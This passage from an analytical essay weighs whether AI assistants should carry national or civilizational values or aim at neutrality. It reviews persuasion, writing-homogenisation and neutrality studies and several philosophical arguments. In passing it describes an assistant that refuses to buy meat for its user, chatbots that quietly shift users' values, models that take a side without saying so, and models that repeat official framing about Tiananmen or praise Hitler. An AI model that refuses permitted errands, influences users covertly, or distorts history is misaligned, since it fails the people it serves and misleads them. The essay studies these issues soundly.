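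Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect, since a person can notice an argument and still like the chatbot that makes it. The sample was small and young, and the result for stricter standards came from only 26 people. But if the effect holds in larger studies, a national assistant could influence how seriously people take issues like nepotism without discussing politics.

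Talking with an AI assistant can shift people's priorities even when the assistant does not take a side. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice about three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. Before writing about the second dilemma, most participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a comparison group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values.

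After writing each piece of advice, participants answered a values questionnaire, from which the researchers calculated

personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE)/7 − (5·CO + 5·ST)/10.

Here OC is openness to change, SE is self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), CO is conservation (such as tradition and security), and ST is self-transcendence, or concern for others. The weights reflect the number of questions about each value. Each score is relative to the person's average answer, so a positive result means personal concerns outweigh social ones.

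All the groups started with a more social than personal focus. Talking to a model increased personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than reading the summary did, a small to moderate effect. This was mainly because people gave more weight to self-enhancement, while their concern for others hardly fell. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference between the groups had disappeared.

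The direction of the change fits the individualist advice that Jeripity Venkata found in models from the same three families. But Rahman and colleagues did not test a Chinese model or anyone outside the United States, so they can't show that a Western outlook caused the change. Conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, and the extra time to think may have contributed.

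Even a brief shift in users' values could matter if it happens while they are making a decision. Someone who consults an assistant before accepting a job, and again before moving away from ageing parents, might give personal concerns more weight than usual in both choices, even if their values are back to what they were a week later.

### Diwali with the details missing

Studies of writing tools provide more direct evidence of homogenisation. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o for completing their sentences.

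The suggestions raised the average cosine similarity between Indian and American texts from 0.48 to 0.54. They moved Indian writing towards the Americans' natural style more than the reverse, though both effects were small. The researchers also trained software to guess the writer's country, and its accuracy on the emails fell from 83% without suggestions to 60% with them. The change therefore went beyond replacing Indian foods and festivals with Western ones.

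For example, a participant writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. One who used the suggestions mentioned lights, sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which could describe many festivals. Similarly, writing about biryani without suggestions produced a recipe for the Malabar style with nutmeg, raita and date chutney, while writing with them produced general praise for its "rich flavors and spices".

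The evidence that people's preferences changed is much weaker. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but Indian participants chose Christmas almost as often without suggestions (3 of 24) as with them (5 of 36). The statistical tests also exaggerate how certain the overall result is, because they compare thousands of pairs of texts from only 118 people. And the study did not check whether the Indian participants still wrote differently after the suggestions stopped.

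### Indoctrination and homogenisation

Critics of national assistants fear indoctrination, and critics of supposedly neutral ones fear a slow loss of cultural differences. The experiments strongly support part of the fear of indoctrination, by showing that a chatbot can change many people's minds by arguing with them. They give much less reason to think a government could do this secretly, at least where users can choose another assistant. The danger is greatest when an assistant argues openly, people consult it about many subjects, and they have no good alternative, though no experiment has tested that combination.

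There is good evidence that assistants make the texts people write with their help more alike, but only weak evidence that they make people's values more alike in a lasting way. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people's priorities moved in a common direction, but their advice did not become more alike. Short experiments are poorly suited to detect small changes across millions of people over many years, which are the main concern, so their failure to find lasting change is only weak evidence that none will occur.

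A national assistant could still cause homogenisation by making people within a country more alike. GPT-4o's suggestions made Indian participants' texts more similar to one another. An "Indian" assistant that always suggested Diwali would suit many Indians better than one that always suggested Christmas, but it would not suit the three who chose Christmas without any prompting. It might also replace Malabar biryani with a standard national recipe.

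## What are the arguments for a national or civilizational identity?

Supporters of national assistants give five main arguments, based on legitimacy, cultural survival, moral formation, candour and rivalry between states. The arguments from cultural survival and candour fall well short of justifying an assistant that openly argues for one nation's values. The argument from legitimacy permits such an assistant if the public chooses it. The arguments from moral formation and rivalry are meant to justify one, but both depend on doubtful steps. Philosophers developed several of these arguments for people, schools and states, and applying them to an assistant is often the weakest step.

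### Legitimacy

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that a community should set the values of the AI systems that shape its public life.

1. AI systems exercise power over people, for example by influencing what they can find out and which options they have.
2. In a democracy, power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can regard its rules as their own work.
3. A company that writes its model's principles alone does not give the public this role.
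4. The public should therefore write the principles.

Abiri's main example of such a company is Anthropic, which is asking people to trust it with political choices, however good its principles are. Abiri adds that a model cannot take part in the public discussion that gives human judges their authority. One illustration is Delphi, a research model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments from Americans. It answered that killing a tyrant was wrong, but that it was okay when the question capitalized "Tyrant". Current models are much less sensitive to such small changes, but they still don't belong to a community.

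Abiri proposes a process for writing an AI constitution, with wide public participation at the start and the end. After a public education campaign, citizens would contribute ideas through hearings and online consultations. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives would then draft the constitution, largely in private, and the public would ratify it, perhaps by referendum. An "AI court" would hear complaints and publish its rulings, for example that a lending model had discriminated against minority neighbourhoods. Developers would have to train later models on both the constitution and the rulings. This requirement would apply to every model in the country above a certain size or capability, including private ones. Abiri expects different countries to adopt very different constitutions.

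*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the general case for letting the public, instead of moral experts, choose an AI's values. It considers an assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user. The refusal is coercive only if the user has no easy alternative. If another assistant will place the order, or the user can walk to a butcher, the refusal is no more coercive than a supermarket that sells only vegan food.

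This is a serious problem for Abiri's proposal, because requiring every leading model in a country to follow one constitution would leave users with fewer alternatives and so create some of the coercion that public ratification is meant to justify. Abiri could reply that users already have fewer alternatives than it seems, since Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese and American models have much the same outlook on private morality. But that similarity is also a reason to want more variety among assistants. Steingrüber and Baum recommend combining expert judgment with public input, and preventing any one assistant from becoming unavoidable.

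They also ask what justifies the procedure, since a fair vote assumes that everyone's vote should count equally, which some of the people affected may reject. And people who disagree deeply may be able to agree only on principles too general to guide a model.

Abiri presents the plan as a thought experiment and concedes practical difficulties. Small or poor countries may be unable to make global companies comply. American courts might treat mandatory training principles as compelled speech, like the flag salute that the Supreme Court barred schools from requiring in 1943. The state may act to enrich public debate under a rival reading of the First Amendment, and Abiri leaves open which reading would prevail.

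Even if these difficulties could be solved, the argument would settle only who should choose an assistant's values, not which values they should choose. A public could ratify a constitution that required assistants to stay neutral. The Apertus charter leans toward neutrality, and the Swiss residents surveyed about it largely approved of it.

### Cultural survival

The argument from cultural survival is based on individual freedom. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that people choose how to live from options that their culture provides and makes meaningful. If the culture decays, they lose some of this freedom, so a liberal state may protect the culture. Yael Tamir's *Liberal Nationalism* (1993) adds that people have an interest in a public life that expresses their national culture. David Miller's *On Nationality* (1995) argues that a shared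 national identity helps citizens trust and accept duties to one another.

None of these books is about AI, so applying them to assistants requires the further assumption that foreign assistants erode cultures. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, believes something like this. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels quotes him warning that American models are "shaping our cultural understanding of the world" and that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways. Mistral sells a European alternative, so the warning also serves its business.

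The evidence for this premise is mixed. Assistants make people's writing more alike, but researchers have not shown that they permanently change a people's values. A defender can answer that waiting decades for proof is too risky for a language with few speakers. This is a good reason for cheap precautions, such as paying for a model that writes Latvian well, but a weaker reason for making the model argue for Latvian values.

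Kymlicka's theory also limits what a community may do to protect itself. He generally accepts external protections, which shield a group from outsiders' decisions, and rejects internal restrictions, which stop its members from questioning its customs. An assistant that speaks fluent Welsh and knows Welsh history is an external protection. If it also pressed a Welsh teenager to keep attending her family's chapel, it would be closer to an internal restriction, especially if she had no other assistant.

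Tamir and Miller set similar limits. Tamir treats the right to a culture as a right of individuals, who may reinterpret their culture or leave it. Miller wants national identity to stay open to revision through public debate, and an assistant that presented the current version as settled would hinder that. Cultural survival therefore justifies assistants that know the local culture and have local defaults users can change, including for nations without a state. An assistant designed around a single Spanish identity could threaten a Catalan user's culture as much as an American one could.

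### Moral formation

*Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, a 1984 lecture by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, makes the case that comes closest to justifying open endorsement. MacIntyre sets out the patriot's reasoning without fully adopting it.

1. People can learn moral rules only in the form that a particular community gives them.
2. What justifies those rules is the good life that people enjoy in particular communities.
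3. People usually stay moral only because others in their community support them and expect it of them.
4. Loyalty to one's community is therefore a precondition of morality, and patriotism is a central virtue.

Michael Walzer's *Thick and Thin* (1994) argues that morality is "thick" from the start, meaning full of local detail, and that people in different societies share only a "thin" part of it. When marchers in Prague carried signs reading "Truth" and "Justice" in 1989, foreigners understood the signs at once, but they might have disagreed with the marchers about what a just health service would look like.

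If a user's parents oppose her career, an assistant limited to thin principles could tell her little except that the choice is hers. An assistant that spoke from within her tradition could tell her what a good daughter owes her parents and why. If moral education requires this kind of guidance, assistants have a reason to openly endorse a tradition, because a list of rival views would not provide it.

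But an assistant can't be a patriot in MacIntyre's sense. "Only Frenchmen can be patriotic about France", MacIntyre says, because patriotism grows out of a person's own history with a country. An assistant has no such history, and its developer could change its nationality by editing the system prompt. A defender of national identity might reply that an assistant could still help to raise patriots, as a school textbook can.

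This reply answers the first premise but not the third, which is about relationships between people. MacIntyre argues that members of a community show each other a kind of respect when they demand a lot of each other morally. If the user took her dilemma to an assistant instead of her grandmother, she would miss some of that respect, even if the assistant gave the same advice. The argument may therefore be a weaker reason to give assistants a nationality than to consult them less.

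The patriotism MacIntyre describes also rules out much of what governments might want from a national assistant. The patriot is unconditionally loyal to the nation as a project that links its past and future, but loyal to its rulers only as long as they serve that project. One of MacIntyre's examples is Adam von Trott, a German patriot whom the Nazis executed after the failed attempt on Hitler's life in 1944.

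Patriots also need a true history, partly to know which of their nation's crimes they should make amends for. MacIntyre calls patriotism irrational in a community that has replaced its real history with a largely fictitious one. A Chinese model undermines this kind of patriotism when it describes the tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a proud parade, as one did in tests by Yang and colleagues.

Finally, MacIntyre concedes that patriotism is "a permanent source of moral danger", because it puts some of a nation's basic commitments beyond criticism. He thinks impartial morality is dangerous too, because it leaves social ties too open to criticism. For instance, an army could not function if its soldiers fought only for causes they had impartially judged to be right. For assistants, the danger of patriotism seems greater, because one model could express the same national loyalty in conversations with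 millions of people. If every assistant were impartial, people would still form loyalties through their families, schools and friends.

### Candour

The argument from candour is that assistants lean in some direction and users can judge a declared leaning more easily than a hidden one, so an assistant should adopt a nation's values and declare them. Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska support part of this argument in *The Technological Republic*. Karp runs Palantir, an American company that makes software for armies and intelligence agencies, and Zamiska is its head of corporate affairs. They write that those who build such technology have a responsibility to "expose and defend their views".

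That responsibility falls on the people who build AI assistants, not on the assistants. Journalists and rivals can answer an executive who defends a view in public, but when an assistant defends the same view in millions of private conversations, often nobody else is there to object.

Another problem with the argument is that developers can disclose an assistant's values without giving it a nation's values. A developer can publish the rules of a neutral assistant, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely do, and a government can hide the rules of a national one. The word "Swiss" on a label tells users very little, even if, as a defender might say, anyone can understand it and few people read a long rulebook. In the experiments on persuasion, Americans resisted a chatbot more when they learned which way its answers might lean, but a Chinese label alone made no clear difference. Labels can also mislead.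 For example, Apertus was taught to follow its Swiss charter using answers rated by a Chinese model.

Candour is therefore a reason to tell users which way an assistant leans on the subject they ask about, which is possible under any of the five designs.

### Rivalry

American companies and officials most often argue from rivalry. They say that authoritarian states build their values into AI and export it, which extends their influence over its users, and that democracies must respond by building in their own values. In *Who will control the future of AI?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2024), describes a choice between a global AI led by the United States and its allies and one used by nations or movements that "don't share our values" to expand their power. He says there is "no third option". Karp and Zamiska similarly argue that Silicon Valley's engineers must help to defend the nation,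 explain what it stands for, and preserve the West's advantage over its adversaries. The White House's AI Action Plan, as quoted by the Washington think tank AEI, calls for international rules that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The first premise is largely true of China, whose law prescribes values for public AI services and whose downloadable models sometimes repeat official framing when used abroad. But it doesn't follow that a democratic assistant should argue for its country. OpenAI's examples of the principles behind "democratic AI" are people's freedom to choose how they direct AI, limits on governments' use of AI to amass control, and a free market. An assistant could satisfy all three without taking a side. Karp and Zamiska's preface likewise discusses what engineers should build and for whom, not what an assistant should tell its users.

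A defender could fill this gap by pointing out that chatbots that argue a case change minds, so a balanced assistant might have less influence than a persuasive authoritarian one. This worry is reasonable, but if people resist a chatbot whose leaning they know and dislike, an openly American assistant might be least persuasive to the wary foreigners it was meant to win over. Telling them accurately what the authoritarian assistant leaves out may work better, and it doesn't require a national identity.

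A model's values are also a poor defence against the abuse of power. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that a model's personality, however good, can never replace the democratic process. The United States has lasted because of its checks and balances, not because all its presidents were virtuous. An assistant trained to love democracy would give little protection if one government or company could retrain it at will. On this view, the urgent task is to keep control of AI widely distributed.

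Authoritarian governments can use the same argument for their own side. The Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia* describes them as arguing that their societies should not have to accept Western values in AI systems. Altman could answer that the two sides are not equivalent, because citizens of a democracy may criticise their government. But this is a defence of free criticism, which people of any nationality can support.

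MacIntyre also distinguishes patriotism from supporting a nation because it champions an ideal. In the First World War, Max Weber supported Germany as the champion of *Kultur*, and Émile Durkheim supported France as the champion of civilisation. Both put the ideal before the nation. Gary Gutting, whose reply to MacIntyre appears in The Dish's *The Morality Of Patriotism* (2012), thinks that America is still trying to live by a morality that seeks "the freedom of everyone". An assistant that held this value would have to criticise the United States whenever it restricted someone's freedom, so its identity would be more liberal than American.

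The fear that "American values" will come to mean one administration's preferences has some basis. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the White House plan, has a section on free speech and American values that also directs officials to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risks. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Sorelle Friedler objects that plans to interfere with AI-generated speech "are not neutral".

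### Does a civilization have agreed values?

Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, argues that people's ideas of the good life are too different to fit one universal model. In his account, Silicon Valley inherited the West's belief in the sovereign individual, while China's values come from Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist beliefs about interdependence. He concludes that each *Grossraum*, or "great cultural space", will decide what its own models may output. This is as much a prediction as a recommendation, and Gardels admits that his contrast simplifies both traditions.

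Gardels treats a government's rules as evidence of a civilization's values. He quotes the Chinese regulator's demand that AI embody core socialist values and not subvert state power. But socialism came to China from Europe, and governments from many traditions forbid subversion. Taiwan shares China's Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist heritage but has no such rule for AI assistants.

Members of a civilization also disagree with one another, as the divided Chinese respondents in the study by Haslett and colleagues show. In *Identity and Violence* (2006), the economist Amartya Sen objects to sorting people by civilization at all, because everyone belongs to many groups at once. Calling India a Hindu civilization, for example, overlooks its very large Muslim population.

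Writers on the "civilization state" offer an answer to who may speak for a civilization. *The China Wave* (2012), by the Chinese political scientist Zhang Weiwei, describes China as both an ancient civilization and a modern state. If that is right, the Chinese state can speak for the civilization. But Korea and Vietnam also have a Confucian heritage, and Beijing has no authority over how they interpret it. Russia's 2023 foreign policy doctrine also describes the country as a civilization of its own, though its peoples include Muslim Tatars and Buddhist Kalmyks. The idea has an uncomfortable precedent in *Grossraum*, the word the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt used in 1939 for a region in which one dominant power keeps outsiders from intervening. In such a region, the strongest state would in effect decide what the civilization's values were.

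No state can claim to speak for the whole of the West, which leaves room for companies to try. Karp and Zamiska credit the West with the modern protection of individual rights against the state. They call the commitment to liberalism uncontroversial and ask what else members of the West share, but leave the question open in the preface to their book. Palantir went further in April 2026 with a 22-point summary of the book. Tech Policy Press' *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat* (2026) quotes the summary's question "inclusion into what?" and its rejection of "a vacant and hollow pluralism", which the article calls regressive.

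The question is worth answering, but Palantir is badly placed to answer it for hundreds of millions of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* that the company won a $30 million contract for a system that helps the American immigration service identify noncitizens and track deportations. Palantir therefore has a business interest in how the United States decides who belongs.

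Some traditions that span several states have recognised authorities. The Catholic Church has procedures for settling its doctrine, so the developer of a Catholic assistant could consult its official teaching. But the Church speaks for people who accept its authority, not for everyone born in Europe. For most civilizations, the argument supports at most some adjustable defaults on matters such as family duty, where the tradition offers guidance.

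### Who speaks for the nation?

A nation has institutions that a civilization lacks, but none of them speaks for all its members.

| Possible source of the assistant's values | Its claim to speak for the nation | What or whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The government in office | It makes the laws and, in a democracy, won an election | Opposition voters, and nearly everyone in a country without free elections |
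| The constitution and courts | They usually outlast governments and can overrule them | Most questions of private life, and people who reject the constitution |
| The majority in a survey | It shows what many ordinary people think | Everyone in the minority |
| A public drafting process | Citizens can argue and change their minds before deciding | People who lose the vote, and people the organisers do not count as members |

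Even an elected government has a weak claim to state its citizens' values. A party may win office with 40% of the vote because of its tax policy, but that does not entitle it to say what the country thinks about marriage. In a passage from *After Virtue* that Quotewise reproduces, MacIntyre describes societies that lack moral consensus, where the government only imposes a bureaucratic unity and it becomes unclear what citizens owe the state. A national assistant that took its values from such a government would wrongly present them as shared by its users.

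Ivan the Terrible conquered Kazan, the capital of a Tatar state, in 1552. Russian histories have often presented this as a step in building Russia, while many Tatars, now a minority in Russia, remember it as the loss of their own state. If a Tatar student asked a Russian national assistant about the conquest, the assistant would have to choose one account or give both. Giving both would be fairer, but it is also much what a neutral assistant would do. A national identity therefore comes closer to pluralist neutrality within the country's borders as it includes more of the country's people.

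Governments often call dissidents disloyal, while dissidents often claim to be the true patriots. On MacIntyre's account, either side may be right, depending on who better serves the nation as a project. Historians may still disagree about this a century later, but an assistant would have to answer while the dissident was still in prison. If the government licensed the assistant, it would probably give the official view. It could avoid this only by reporting the dispute without taking a side, even though the dispute is about what loyalty to the nation requires.

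If nationality depends on ancestry and culture, an Iranian family in Los Angeles belongs to the Iranian nation, but an Afghan worker who has lived in Tehran for 20 years may not. Abiri's argument that people should help write the rules they live under suggests that the worker belongs and the family may not, though Abiri mostly writes about citizens. The family may have left Iran because they rejected its government's values, yet still want the assistant that speaks the best Persian. If the Iranian state built that assistant, they could get those values along with the language. Having an assistant that knows Iran's language and culture without endorsing its government's values would matter more to them than to most users in Iran.

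**Disputed territories.** Abiri's constitution would apply within a jurisdiction, so the jurisdiction's borders must already be settled. India and Pakistan both claim all of Kashmir. Before a referendum there on an assistant's values, someone would have to decide who could vote and which country's constitution was on the ballot, and those are the questions in dispute. In practice, the state that controls a place decides which assistants work there. If India adopted Abiri's scheme, a student in Srinagar would get an assistant with an Indian constitution, even if she didn't think the city should be part of India.

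## What are the arguments for neutrality, and can an assistant be neutral?

The main arguments for neutrality are that it respects people who disagree and limits the power of whoever controls an assistant. Perfect neutrality is impossible, but in a large American test, simple balanced answers earned fairly high approval from both sides of most disputes. The same method would be much harder to use for disputes between nations.

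### Fair terms among people who disagree

The best-known philosophical argument comes from John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993).

1. In a free society, reasonable people reach different views about religion, morality and how to live, because the evidence is complex and their experiences differ.
2. Only a state that used force could end this disagreement.
3. A state's power belongs to all its citizens, so its basic rules need reasons that all of them could reasonably accept.
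4. No single view of the good life can supply such reasons.
5. The basic rules should therefore not rest on one.

Rawls does not claim that all views are equally true. A Catholic and an atheist can each think the other badly mistaken and still support religious freedom for their own reasons. In a passage that Fisher and colleagues quote, Rawls says neutrality may mean that the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is a general view of what is good and right in life. Neutrality in this sense restricts a state's aims but allows its policies to have unequal effects.

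Rawls applied the argument to a society's main institutions, not to the inner life of churches, universities or clubs. By that standard, a company may sell a Catholic assistant, just as a publisher may sell a Catholic newspaper. But if a state requires people to use an assistant, or answers questions about benefits through one, citizens have the same claim to fair treatment as they would at a government office. Rawls's argument is therefore stronger against an official national assistant than against a partisan private one. A private assistant that nearly everyone relies on falls somewhere in between, depending on how easily users can switch.

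*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) gives a reason for neutrality that does not depend on state power. An assistant with many users must answer millions of controversial questions that its designers never foresaw, and no designer can work out the correct moral stance on every issue in every country. The assistant therefore needs a sensible default, and Stray thinks the fairest one treats people who disagree with equal respect, even if some of their opinions deserve none. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, which Stray co-wrote, argues that the public needs some assistants that people on all sides use and trust, not that every assistant must be neutral.

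### A toolkit for whoever is in charge

Another argument for neutrality concerns the power to choose a model's values. Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that the methods developers use to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from explaining a historical event. These methods work for whoever chooses the values, so improving them for safety also makes them more useful to censors.

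Such a person can intervene at any stage, from choosing the training text to editing the system prompt. Filtering the training text has the deepest effect, because the model never learns what the filter removed. A filter that checks finished answers has a shallower effect but works immediately.

Ball and Hackemann give examples from both governments and companies. China's regulator reportedly had developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that a model must refuse. These numbers are at least ten times the minimums in the later national standard. About half of the questions to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Party. *Financial Times* journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" Grok answers he disliked,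 and Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because of edits to its system prompt. Grok praised Hitler after one instruction to be more "politically incorrect".

One argument for neutrality is that a later government could misuse even a well-meant national identity. Suppose a government builds an assistant that argues for the constitution. The next government inherits the training data, the staff who rate answers, and a public used to hearing the assistant take sides, so it only has to change the message. If people instead expect an assistant to present both sides, they are more likely to notice when it stops.

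But a norm of neutrality offers limited protection. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government that wants to censor can ban foreign models. Such a government can also call a slanted assistant neutral, and the American order on "woke AI" shows that a rule in favour of neutrality can still single out one side. Ball and Hackemann therefore put more trust in outside audits, censorship tests that cover many countries, and competition among developers. They don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards can also do great harm.

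### Why perfect neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that every response to a political question, including silence, takes some kind of position. A moderate answer expresses a moderate view, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. If a tenant asks whether her landlord may evict her and the assistant declines to answer, the landlord benefits. The ideal of neutrality also favours tolerance and civility over values that conflict with them.

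Neutrality is also difficult to verify, since nobody can fully predict an answer's effects or know the developer's intentions. It is technically difficult to achieve because models learn from slanted text and from people with opinions. A model's answers also vary, so one that is balanced on average can still give a user a one-sided answer.

These points are mostly right, but they don't rule out neutrality altogether. The problems with effects and intentions hardly affect equal treatment, the kind of neutrality that Patten prefers. Anyone can test for equal treatment by asking an assistant for an essay on each side of gun control and comparing the two. An assistant can also set out two views without adopting the midpoint between them. The technical obstacles apply to every design, so they would also prevent a developer from giving a model a perfectly Swiss identity.

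Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies these approaches to an invented case in which a user asks whether her country should bring back conscription.

| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
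| One answer | Avoidance | It explains how conscription works, but not whether to bring it back | It may frustrate her, or seem to endorse current policy |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It gives all the reasonable views | The answer may be long, and someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | A biased answer can still influence her |
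| Whole model | Uniform neutrality | It gives every user the same answer | It can't adapt to her, and the shared answer may still lean |
| Whole model | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leaning | It reinforces what she already thinks |
| Whole model | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| All models | Neutrality through diversity | Assistants with different leanings compete | Users may find the contradictions confusing |

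No model could use all eight, because uniform and reflective neutrality are opposites. Reflective neutrality is hardly neutral, since an assistant that tells each user what they want to hear is taking that user's side.

Neutrality through diversity could even be an argument for national assistants. A French, an Indian and a Brazilian assistant that each argued for its own country might give the world a fairer range of views than three American assistants with similar outlooks. This is a good argument as long as people can switch between assistants. People in a country that blocks foreign assistants would hear only one side.

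Fisher and colleagues also checked which approximations of neutrality some models from 2024 and early 2025 used. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers, who study neutrality, don't want it everywhere, and had decided that these questions needed a direct answer. The percentages are rough because GPT-4o classified the answers and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement.

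### Should an assistant promote good lives instead?

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that the state should not aim to be neutral. He thinks people need to shape their own lives, but that this freedom is valuable only when they use it for something worthwhile. Many worthwhile options also depend on a society's support. A couple can't marry, for example, in a society that has no institution of marriage. He concludes that the state should encourage good ways of life and discourage worthless ones, mostly through measures such as subsidies and taxes rather than force.

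This is a reasonable objection to assistants being neutral about everything. An assistant would be a poor adviser if it gave equal support to a user spending his savings on a training course and spending them at a casino. But Raz believed that there are many good lives and that nobody can combine them all. An assistant that followed his theory would help one user become a good nun and another a good surgeon, and would have no reason to prefer the Brazilian way of life to the Japanese one. Raz also warned that ambitious policies of this kind could provoke civil strife even if they were sound.

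Another objection is that neutrality is a liberal, Western value presented as universal. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, in "The Politics of Recognition" (1992), calls liberalism "a fighting creed" that cannot claim complete cultural neutrality. In Taylor's view, the liberal separation of religion from politics grew out of Christianity, and many Muslims do not accept it. An assistant has the same problem when it gives advice about religion or careers. If a woman asks whether to leave her parents' faith, an assistant that leaves the choice to her assumes she has the right to make it.

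Neutrality therefore reflects some values of its own, but this doesn't make it exclusively Western. In *Identity and Violence*, Sen points to the Mughal emperor Akbar, who defended religious tolerance in India in the 1590s, when Europeans were still burning heretics. The objection also doesn't show that a national identity would be fairer. An assistant that argued for the majority's faith would suit the woman's parents, but it would help her less in thinking the question through and would treat followers of minority faiths worse.

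Rawls accepted part of the objection. *The Law of Peoples* (1999) describes an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices, but people of other religions can worship freely and the government consults all groups. Rawls thinks liberal countries should tolerate it as an equal member of international society. The argument of *Political Liberalism* therefore supports neutrality within a democracy, but it does not show that an official assistant in a country like Kazanistan must be neutral.

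### How maximum equal approval works

Neutrality might be more achievable if it meant giving an answer that people on each side accept as fair. Stray rejects another definition, that a neutral assistant never changes anyone's mind. An assistant trained to meet that definition would have to hide good arguments, because they sometimes change people's minds.

Under maximum equal approval, by contrast, people on each side judge the answer. In Stray's version, they say whether it fairly represents their view alongside others, rather than whether they would have chosen it. This resembles Wikipedia's policy that all major participants in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately.

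Suppose a developer has five possible answers to the question about conscription and surveys supporters and opponents. The figures are invented.

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case for conscription only | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Case against only | 35% | 75% | 40 points |
| Strong case for each side | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Vague remarks about both sides | 45% | 45% | 0 points |
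| Refusal | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

The developer first discards any answer if another one does better with one side and at least as well with the other. This eliminates the vague remarks and the refusal, since both sides prefer the strong case for each side. The three remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier, P. From these the developer picks the answer with the smallest gap:

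y* = the answer y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval. The result is the strong case for each side. Without the first step, the developer could have chosen the refusal, which has a gap of zero because both sides dislike it equally.

The size of each side doesn't affect which answer has maximum equal approval. If 90% of the country supported conscription, the one-sided case for it would have 75% approval overall, compared with about 60% for the balanced answer, but maximum equal approval would still select the balanced answer. This protects minorities in a way that a simple popularity vote does not.

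### A test with 7,434 Americans

In May 2026, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* tested this definition on 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration. The researchers adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and others strongly slanted. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs.

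The 7,434 participants gave their own positions on four issues and rated one answer on each without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree" that they approve of the answer) to 1 ("strongly agree"). The table shows average ratings, not shares of people. The last column shows how often each answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

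| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
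| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Both sides' approval was less than 10% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side, and their fairness ratings were at most 2% lower. An assistant could therefore give balanced answers without losing most partisan users, at least if no rival seemed much better.

GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal on average, though most models' usual answers pleased conservatives more than liberals on school vouchers and on whether the Constitution should protect hate speech. Grok barely leaned overall, but only because its liberal leanings on some issues cancelled out its conservative leanings on others. Its answers were on the Pareto frontier for just one of the 20 issues. On the other 19, some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

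A simple instruction to give a balanced answer raised GPT-5.4's approval among conservatives by 0.08 and lowered it among liberals by only 0.03. This is some evidence that a model's lean is partly a choice, not an unavoidable result of its training data, though it comes from one model and one format.

Still, average approval on either side rarely exceeded 0.70, a little below "agree". On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they got the balanced answer instead of one that took their side, and on moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Some people objected to any mention of the other side. One wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". People also gave lower ratings to answers to slanted questions, the kind an angry user is likely to ask.

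### Would this work between nations?

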